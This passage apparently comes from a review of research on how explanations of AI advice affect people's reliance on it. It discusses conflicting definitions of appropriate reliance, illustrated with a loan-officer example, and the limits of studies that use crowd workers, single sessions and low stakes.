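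Other experiments also found that higher ratings or trust did not mean better performance. Han Liu and colleagues (2021) let some participants explore how changing a defendant's details would affect a prediction. These participants rated the explanations as more useful than those given fixed explanations did, but their decisions were no more accurate. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence raised trust without improving accuracy. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants rated simplified text as more useful than the tree, even though the tree led to better predictions.

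Researchers who measure behaviour instead of using questionnaires still disagree about which behaviour to count. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 studies by how they defined appropriate reliance. Ten used the traditional definition, which is based only on the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Another ten also used the person's first answer, and counted only cases where that answer differed from the advice. The remaining two defined appropriate reliance by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful.

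Suppose an AI is wrong about 20 loan applicants. A loan officer had already made the same mistake on 8 of them and keeps those answers. The officer was right at first about the other 12 but switches to the AI's answer on 3. The traditional definition counts all 11 wrong final answers as over-reliance, a rate of 11 out of 20, or 55%. The second definition excludes the 8 shared mistakes and counts only the 3 switches out of 12, or 25%. A reviewer who compared a 55% rate for one explanation with a 25% rate for another could mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in how well the explanations work.

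Raees and Papangelis listed which measures had improved reliance in individual studies, but didn't pool the effects. They list deductive explanations as successful because of one experiment by Federico Cau and colleagues (2023), and explanations based on examples or weights as having no effect. This favours reasoning from a rule, whereas Buçinca's result favoured examples, and one experiment on each side isn't enough to decide between them.

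The other successes on the list had little to do with the form of the explanation. They included giving people a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice. Similarly, people in the flat-price experiments were less easily misled when they had made their own estimate first. A bank might therefore gain more by changing when its loan officers see the AI's advice than by rewriting the explanation.

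### Who took part, and for how long

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay. The studies averaged about 309 participants, so their samples were often large enough. The greater problem was that 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. All the experiments in the 2022 meta-analysis also took place online.

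This limits what the results can show about rules in particular. An experienced loan officer may spot that a rule treats seasonal workers unfairly, whereas a crowd worker may have no reason to object. Expertise won't always help, since the doctors in Han's study trusted explanations that agreed with their medical knowledge even when the explanations had very low fidelity. Results from people who have never assessed a loan can't establish the direction of the effect among loan officers, so it has to be tested with them directly.

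Most studies also measured reliance in a single session, so people had little time to learn a system's weaknesses or to stop reading its explanations. Either could change how explanation formats rank. A rule list that seems slow on the first day might become quick to use after a month, but people might also stop checking whether a familiar rule suits the case. Raees and Papangelis add that studies rarely measure whether people lose their own skills as they come to depend on an AI.

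Low stakes are a further difficulty. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong answer may lose a few cents, while a loan officer may harm an applicant or have to answer for a bad loan. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account, people should check more carefully when the stakes are higher, so explanations that are worth checking should become more useful. Their participants over-relied less when more money was at stake, but the sums were tiny. People under time pressure at work might check less despite the higher stakes.

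Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI, with advice the researchers had prepared. This lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, but it can also make errors more frequent or more obvious than in real use. In nearly all of this research, participants make the decisions themselves. We can't infer from the accuracy of a loan officer's choices whether a refused applicant, who has no decision to make and no other cases to compare, would trust a rule more than a list of weights.
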